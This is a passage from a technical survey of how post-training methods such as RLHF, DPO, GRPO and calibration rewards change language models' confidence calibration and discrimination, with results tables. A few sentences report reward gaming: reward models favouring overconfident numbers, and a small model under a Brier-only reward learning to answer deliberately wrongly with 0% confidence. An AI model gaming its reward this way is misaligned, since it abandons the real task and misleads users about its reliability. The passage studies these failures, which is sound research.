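A more direct way to look for information lost in post-training is to have the base and post-trained models score the same answers. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had a post-trained model answer questions, then fed each answer to its base model and averaged the probabilities the base model gave to the answer's tokens. This can change how the answers rank by confidence, which temperature scaling can't do when each answer has a single confidence score.

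The table gives ECE and Brier score on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, for the post-trained model's own token probability, the same signal after temperature scaling with labelled answers, and the base model's reading:

| Post-trained model | Own probability | Own probability, rescaled | Base model's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173, 0.209 | 0.023, 0.170 | 0.031, 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341, 0.312 | 0.090, 0.185 | 0.112, 0.179 |
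| OLMo 2 7B | 0.212, 0.247 | 0.029, 0.194 | 0.027, 0.195 |

For Llama and OLMo, the last two columns are nearly identical. The answers are the same, so the uncertainty term is the same, and because little calibration error remains, the two signals must have similar resolution. On these questions, the post-trained models' probabilities were therefore about as informative as the base models' and only needed rescaling.

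The results were different on MMLU, where the base model's reading had Brier scores of 0.147, 0.147 and 0.172 for the three models, against 0.180, 0.162 and 0.190 for DACA. Calibration error was low for both methods, so at least part of the difference is probably in resolution, which suggests that post-training had lost some information about which options were right. The amount lost is uncertain because ordinary temperature scaling gave Llama a Brier score of 0.202. DACA and ordinary temperature scaling both apply a temperature to the same signal, so their scores shouldn't differ by that much, and the methods may have measured confidence in different ways.

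If the loss is real, it could have occurred during supervised training. That would fit the finding that DPO and RLVR left the recalibrated Brier score unchanged. To test for this loss, Tan and colleagues compared only the start and end of post-training.

The base models weren't always well calibrated either. On three other sets of factual questions, their readings had ECEs between 0.16 and 0.32. An average over tokens measures how predictable the wording is, and a wrong answer can be just as predictable as a right one.

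### Three ways to train the same model further

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) reported AUROC in *Know When You're Wrong*. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose post-training had already ended with reinforcement learning, and trained three versions of it further on the same seven tasks. Each version used a different method: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

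For multiple-choice tasks, they used the token probability of the chosen label. For open questions, they used a version of P(True) in which the model replies "Yes" or "No". The averages over the seven tasks were:

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
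| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

DPO improved ECE but worsened AUROC, so measuring ECE alone would have missed the decline. AUROC fell most on grade-school mathematics, from 0.773 to 0.629. GRPO left average AUROC almost unchanged.

The reward explains the shape of the GRPO model's confidence. In training, it received 1 point for a correct verdict on its own answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model says "Yes" with probability x, the expected reward is

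$$px + (1-p)(1-x)$$

This is linear in x, so the best policy is to always answer "Yes" when p is above 0.5 and always "No" when it is below. The penalty for moving away from the starting model could make the policy less extreme, but Xie and colleagues set its weight, β, to 0.001. At p = 0.6, the expected reward for "Yes" is 0.2 higher than for "No", so the optimal policy's log-odds of "Yes" would be 200 higher than the starting model's.

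The results on TriviaQA show almost exactly this step. The table sorts each model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence and shows six of them:

| Group | GRPO: confidence, accuracy | Supervised: confidence, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least confident) | 0.000, 14% | 0.119, 5% |
| 4 | 0.000, 30% | 0.312, 23% |
| 5 | 0.011, 44% | 0.457, 44% |
| 6 | 0.959, 67% | 0.644, 64% |
| 7 | 1.000, 79% | 0.784, 81% |
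| 10 (most confident) | 1.000, 96% | 0.938, 98% |

The GRPO model's confidence jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 where accuracy passes 50%. Its confidence still ranks answers well, with an AUROC of 0.869 on this task. Groups 7 and 10 both have a confidence of 1.000 when rounded to three decimal places, but their accuracies are 79% and 96%, so differences lost in rounding still separate better answers from worse ones. An evaluator with the full token probabilities could recalibrate them, but rounding the probabilities first would discard much of the information.

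The step makes confidence thresholds nearly useless to someone using the model. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Before supervised fine-tuning, the model already had a similar step, and raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

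Xie and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as restoring what reinforcement learning had damaged. The fall in ECE fits that description, but the rise in AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 is harder to interpret. No single order-preserving mapping could have produced that rise, so fine-tuning must have changed which answers received higher confidence. The training data included thousands of the model's own answers, labeled right or wrong. The model could have learned from these which questions it tends to get wrong, as a probe does, even if reinforcement learning had damaged nothing. To show damage, they would have needed the AUROC of the same model before its original reinforcement learning.

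Comparing the three methods is more informative because they all used the same questions and labels. Only supervised fine-tuning, whose loss is a proper scoring rule, clearly improved discrimination on average. However, the comparison covers only one model, and the methods differed in other ways, such as the construction of wrong answers for DPO.

How an evaluator reads the token probabilities can matter as much as how developers trained the model. Xie and colleagues divided the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all the allowed labels. Without this step, the label's probability partly measures how likely the model is to follow the answer format, because some of the probability goes to other ways of starting the reply. On yes-or-no reading questions, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had an AUROC of 0.457 with the raw probability and 0.788 with the normalized one.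 An evaluator who used the raw probability would have concluded that the model's probabilities didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

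## How post-training changes stated confidence

When a model writes "95%" after an answer, the digits have their own token probabilities, so training can change the stated number without changing the probability of the answer. In preference training, the reward model scores the whole reply, including any stated confidence, by how good it looks. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the reward usually doesn't depend on the stated number.

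### Numbers that please a reward model

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF worsened both the ECE and the AUC of Llama-70B's token probabilities. Their AUC is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers kept, with the least confident discarded first, so it depends on accuracy as well as discrimination. They also asked five RLHF models for an answer and a probability.

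Many such models didn't provide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues compared the stated numbers with agreement among ten samples. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, they found:

| Model | ECE: sampling agreement, stated | AUC: sampling agreement, stated |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140, 0.068 | 0.869, 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024 | 0.950, 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049 | 0.915, 0.839 |
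| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072 | 0.882, 0.903 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151, 0.071 | 0.865, 0.793 |

On trivia, stated confidence had a lower ECE for all five models but also a lower AUC for three of them, so it was better calibrated but not clearly more informative. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence had the higher AUC for four of the five, including GPT-4 (0.622 against 0.462), perhaps because a model can repeat a misconception in all ten samples.

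All five models had already gone through RLHF, so these results don't show how RLHF changed their stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after preference training. On multiple-choice questions, the earlier versions' confidence ratings covered much of a scale from 0 to 10, while the preference-trained versions' ratings were mostly near the top.

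To look for the cause, they took replies from RewardBench, which tests reward models on pairs of better and worse replies. They made two copies of each reply and added a random confidence rating, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the reply was the worse one in its pair.

A preference like this can hide information without destroying it. Suppose a model writes "high" rather than "low" with probability 0.8 after answers that are probably right, and 0.3 after doubtful ones. If "high" earns an extra reward of 2β in both cases, the formula from the last section multiplies the odds of "high" by e² ≈ 7.4, and the probabilities become 0.97 and 0.76. A model that always writes its most likely word would now write "high" after both kinds of answer, but the probability it gives to "high" would still be lower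 after the doubtful ones.

Leng and colleagues also ran RLHF themselves, on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. Ordinary RLHF raised ECE and lowered AUROC. They then retrained the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on better replies and to low confidence on worse ones. For Llama on grade-school mathematics, using this reward model reduced ECE by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary RLHF.

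Their other remedy leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its score r, which is calculated without the stated confidence. If s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1 and r̄ is a running average of recent scores, the new reward is r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5). This also reduced ECE, but the new reward is linear in s, so it favours extreme numbers over calibrated ones, like the GRPO reward in the last section.

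### A reward that ignores doubt

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) typically gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Declining to answer also gets 0, so guessing is better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A guess with a 10% chance, for example, averages 0.1. The reward is the same whether the model states 99% confidence in its guess or 10%.

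In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. After training, the model got 63.0% right. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy would get these scores by stating 100% every time.

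That could describe model C or model D. But the average token probability of the same answers had an AUROC of 0.72, so the model resembled C in that its output contained information that its stated confidence didn't.

### Scoring the stated number

Damani and colleagues' alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier score from the reward for a right answer. With stated confidence c and outcome z, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the reward is

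$$z - (c - z)^2$$

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The average reward is therefore highest when c = p. At p = 0.6, stating 0.95 gives an average reward of 0.24, while stating 0.60 gives 0.36. When c = p, the average reward is p², so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. Under the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns the maximum reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to answer this way, with an accuracy of zero and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.005.

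The logarithmic score also fails in RLCR, even though it is proper. If an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, honestly reporting 50% confidence earns an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 earned by a surely wrong answer with 0% confidence. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty causes the same problem whenever the chance of being correct is below 50%.

This can make a higher AUROC misleading. On hard questions, the 3-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.88 and an accuracy of 23% when trained with a reward called Brier-2, compared with an AUROC of 0.67 and an accuracy of 42% with a reward equivalent to RLCR's. Brier-2 may have helped the model separate its right answers from its wrong ones partly because the model gave up on questions it could sometimes have answered, which made its errors easy to recognise.

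Even with the right weights, RLCR only weakly rewards improvement on hard questions. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under RLVR. The usual training algorithm rescales rewards within each group of responses, which may offset some of this difference.

### Did RLCR add information?

Damani and colleagues tested the HotpotQA models on new HotpotQA questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table gives AUROC, then ECE:

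| Confidence signal | HotpotQA | Average of the six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.54, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| RLVR model, stated | 0.50, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.46 |
| RLVR model, token probability | 0.72, 0.36 | 0.60, 0.42 |
| RLVR model, linear probe | 0.55, 0.10 | 0.53, 0.38 |
| RLVR model, separate classifier | 0.66, 0.07 | 0.58, 0.24 |
| RLCR model, stated | 0.69, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.21 |

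RLCR did more than rescale the stated numbers, since a rescaling that preserves their order could not have raised their AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. But on HotpotQA, the RLVR model's token probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, even though the RLVR model had no training on confidence. RLCR may therefore have mainly taught the model to state information that was already available. On the other six datasets, the RLCR model's stated confidence was clearly better than any signal from the RLVR model.

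The Brier score on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but most of that improvement did not require telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Stating a confidence of 63%, the RLVR model's accuracy, for every answer would have scored 0.23.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter agent that estimated its chance of success at each step. In the first steps of a task, where the success rate was 20.1%, training reduced the Brier score from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157, depending on the reward. An agent that always stated 20.1% would have scored 0.161. AUROC rose by between 0.048 and 0.101, so the agent learned more than the average success rate.

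The results were different after RLCR training on mathematics problems. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67 and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.47 and 0.26 for the RLVR model. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.52, probably because the model had already reached an answer in its reasoning. A separate classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, so the reasoning and answer contained information that neither token probability nor RLCR's stated confidence fully captured.

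### Better calibration with worse discrimination

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tracked Qwen3-8B during training with RLCR and two related methods. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.238–0.258 to 0.078–0.142, and the Brier score also improved. But AUROC, which measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, fell from 0.708–0.735 to 0.641–0.680.

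Their explanation is that the model tries too few numbers. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model happens to write, and Qwen3-8B produced fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values, on average, in eight responses to a question. If the model writes value i with probability π_i and that value has an expected reward u_i, the gradient for its logit is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where ū is the average reward over all the values the model might write. Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 with probability 0.99 and 0.30 with probability 0.01. The gradient towards 0.30 is then only about 0.004, whereas it would be 0.106 if the model wrote the two numbers equally often. Eight responses would include even one 0.30 only 8% of the time.

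A model that states the same confidence for every answer can still reduce ECE by lowering that number, without learning which answers should get lower confidence. This better explains why AUROC might not rise than why it fell.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each training question and scored each response 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each response's target confidence was halfway between its score and the question's success rate. If 30 of the 50 were right, the target was 0.8 for the right responses and 0.3 for the wrong ones. They then selected equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the training data covered the whole range of confidence.

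The table shows AUROC, then ECE, averaged over eight sets of mathematics questions like those in training and eight sets of general questions. The next part describes DCPO, a related method.

| Further training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719, 0.344 | 0.657, 0.469 |
| RLVR | 0.732, 0.315 | 0.642, 0.515 |
| CalibSFT | 0.799, 0.142 | 0.612, 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.824, 0.145 | 0.694, 0.312 |
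| DCPO | 0.782, 0.122 | 0.681, 0.324 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863, 0.086 | 0.713, 0.182 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.851, 0.104 | 0.728, 0.173 |

In these final tests, unlike in the training curves, RLCR and DCPO had higher AUROCs than the original model. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the averages give equal weight to each question set, including three competitions with only 30 problems each. Another method, C3RL, did show the pattern from the training curves. It lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.344 to 0.281 but also lowered AUROC from 0.719 to 0.684.

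CalibSFT improved both measures for every reinforcement learning method that Wang and colleagues tested. But a wider range of confidence values doesn't guarantee better discrimination. Without the balancing step, the fine-tuned model concentrated its stated confidence on about three values instead of about 30, yet its AUROC was slightly higher (0.817 against 0.799). The wider range may help mainly by giving the later reinforcement learning more values to try.

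### Choosing a target for confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration when a model is overconfident. Right responses tend to have higher confidence, so making them more common also raises average confidence. However, their proof holds accuracy fixed in the calibration target, even though training raises it. Moving 1% of probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy by one percentage point and average confidence by at most one, so this shift can't make the model more overconfident.

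The DCPO training method rewards a model's reasoning and answer tokens for correctness and its confidence tokens for calibration. On five sets of mathematics problems, it reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and made the model 4.3 percentage points more accurate than RLCR did. Wang and colleagues found no such accuracy advantage. In their mathematics tests, DCPO had a lower ECE than RLCR but also a lower AUROC.

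The form of the calibration reward may explain some of this. According to *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), DCPO penalizes the absolute difference between stated confidence and a target that combines a response's correctness with the question's success rate. Suppose the success rate is 60% and the two are weighted equally, as in CalibSFT. The target is then 0.8 for a correct response and 0.3 for an incorrect one. If the model can't tell which of its responses are correct, always stating 0.8 gives an average penalty of 0.20, while stating the calibrated 0.6 gives 0.24. With a squared penalty, the average would be lowest at 0.6.

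*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) avoids mixing two kinds of confidence by having the model state them separately. Before reasoning, the model states a confidence whose target is its success rate on the question. After answering, it states another, whose target is whether that particular answer is correct. Only the second number can separate right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

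On mathematics, CALIBER reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's ECE by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single confidence. It also had the highest AUROC, so it improved both the scale of the model's confidence and how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. For a 30-billion-parameter model, it had the lowest ECE but not the highest AUROC.

### Training the answers instead of the number

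*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), which trains a model on how well its answers agree with each other, without asking it for a numerical confidence. CSR samples eight answers to each training question. On top of the ordinary correctness reward, it gives a bonus to right answers for agreeing with the others and to wrong answers for differing from them. If three of the eight are wrong in the same way, each agrees with two of the seven others and gets a bonus of 5/7. If the three wrong answers all differ, each agrees with none of the others and gets a bonus of 1.

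Yu and colleagues then calculated confidence from how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. They trained on HotpotQA and averaged the results over HotpotQA and three other question sets. The table shows AUROC, then ECE:

| Model family | Original | RLVR | CSR | RLCR, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.747, 0.173 | 0.767, 0.186 | 0.834, 0.108 | 0.702, 0.163 |
| Qwen | 0.788, 0.259 | 0.782, 0.258 | 0.868, 0.111 | 0.703, 0.199 |
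| Mistral | 0.743, 0.201 | 0.748, 0.206 | 0.805, 0.130 | 0.675, 0.184 |

The first three columns of results use the same measure of confidence, so CSR improved discrimination as well as calibration. The comparison with RLCR is less fair because CSR's confidence comes from several samples, while RLCR's comes from a single reply. CSR also doesn't train the model's stated confidence, so it helps only an evaluator who can sample repeatedly.

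### Teaching a small model to state what its samples show

In the preregistered study *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to state in one reply the confidence that ten sampled answers would indicate. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a target confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

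Calculating this target requires the answer key, so it differs from sampling agreement. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, agreement is 100% but the target is 5%.

The registered plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. Nearly all the remaining confidence targets were high, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence. On 1,000 new trivia questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the experiment failed by the rules set in advance.

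Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The paper gives the gain as 0.168, which doesn't match the difference between the two AUROCs. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets scored 0.501, so practice with the format can't explain the improvement.

The retrained model almost always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%. Its answers were correct 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.18. Replacing each stated confidence with the matching accuracy would remove nearly all of that error. However, the model's accuracy on trivia was 7.5 percentage points lower than before retraining.

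Much of the information was probably available before fine-tuning. At that point, a probe on the middle layer had an AUROC of 0.837, and a measure based on the probabilities of the first answer token had an AUROC of 0.701. But the probe had also learned from labelled answers.

### Information that was there, and information from the labels

When training makes stated confidence more informative, the model may have learned to report a signal it already had, or it may have learned from the labels which kinds of question it gets wrong. In the running example, if the wording of a question shows which group it belongs to, training could teach model D to state 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 just as well as model C.

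Testing on another subject helps separate the two explanations. If the new questions' wording doesn't reveal their difficulty, what D learned won't help, and its AUROC should return to 0.5. C's AUROC should stay above 0.5 if its signal works across subjects.

CalibSFT on its own looks more like D. It raised AUROC on mathematics, but on general questions AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, even as ECE dropped from 0.469 to 0.255. The model seems to have learned to state lower confidence everywhere, but what it learned about its errors applied mainly to mathematics.

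RLCR's discrimination carried over from HotpotQA to other question sets much better than the separate classifier's did. The classifier had learned from labelled answers to the same kind of questions. On HotpotQA it did almost as well as RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.69, but on the other sets it scored 0.58 against 0.68. Damani and colleagues averaged these AUROCs over separate question sets, so the model couldn't have raised its score just by stating lower confidence on the harder sets.

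The evidence from Cacioli's model is weaker. On MMLU exam questions, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, but accuracy also rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. Such a large jump in accuracy after training on trivia suggests that the new answer format helped, so the two AUROCs are based on quite different sets of errors.

Whether a confidence signal transfers to other tasks doesn't settle whether it reflects the model's own reliability. A model could learn general signs of difficulty, such as obscure names, that work in many subjects without reflecting its own reliability. A real signal may also fail to transfer if it exists only for one kind of task.

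Comparing a model's hidden states before and after training can provide further evidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward algebraically identical to RLCR's, and its ECE on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049. Before training, the hidden states at the position of the confidence number led to a high number whether the answer was right or wrong. Afterwards, they led to low numbers for many wrong answers, while the model's internal representations remained similar overall. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had. To test this directly, an evaluator could train a probe on the original model's hidden states and check whether it predicts errors as well as the trained model's stated confidence does.

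RLCR's calibration carried over to other datasets less well than its discrimination did. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the others, though recalibrating its stated confidence with labelled answers from each dataset could probably correct much of the increase.
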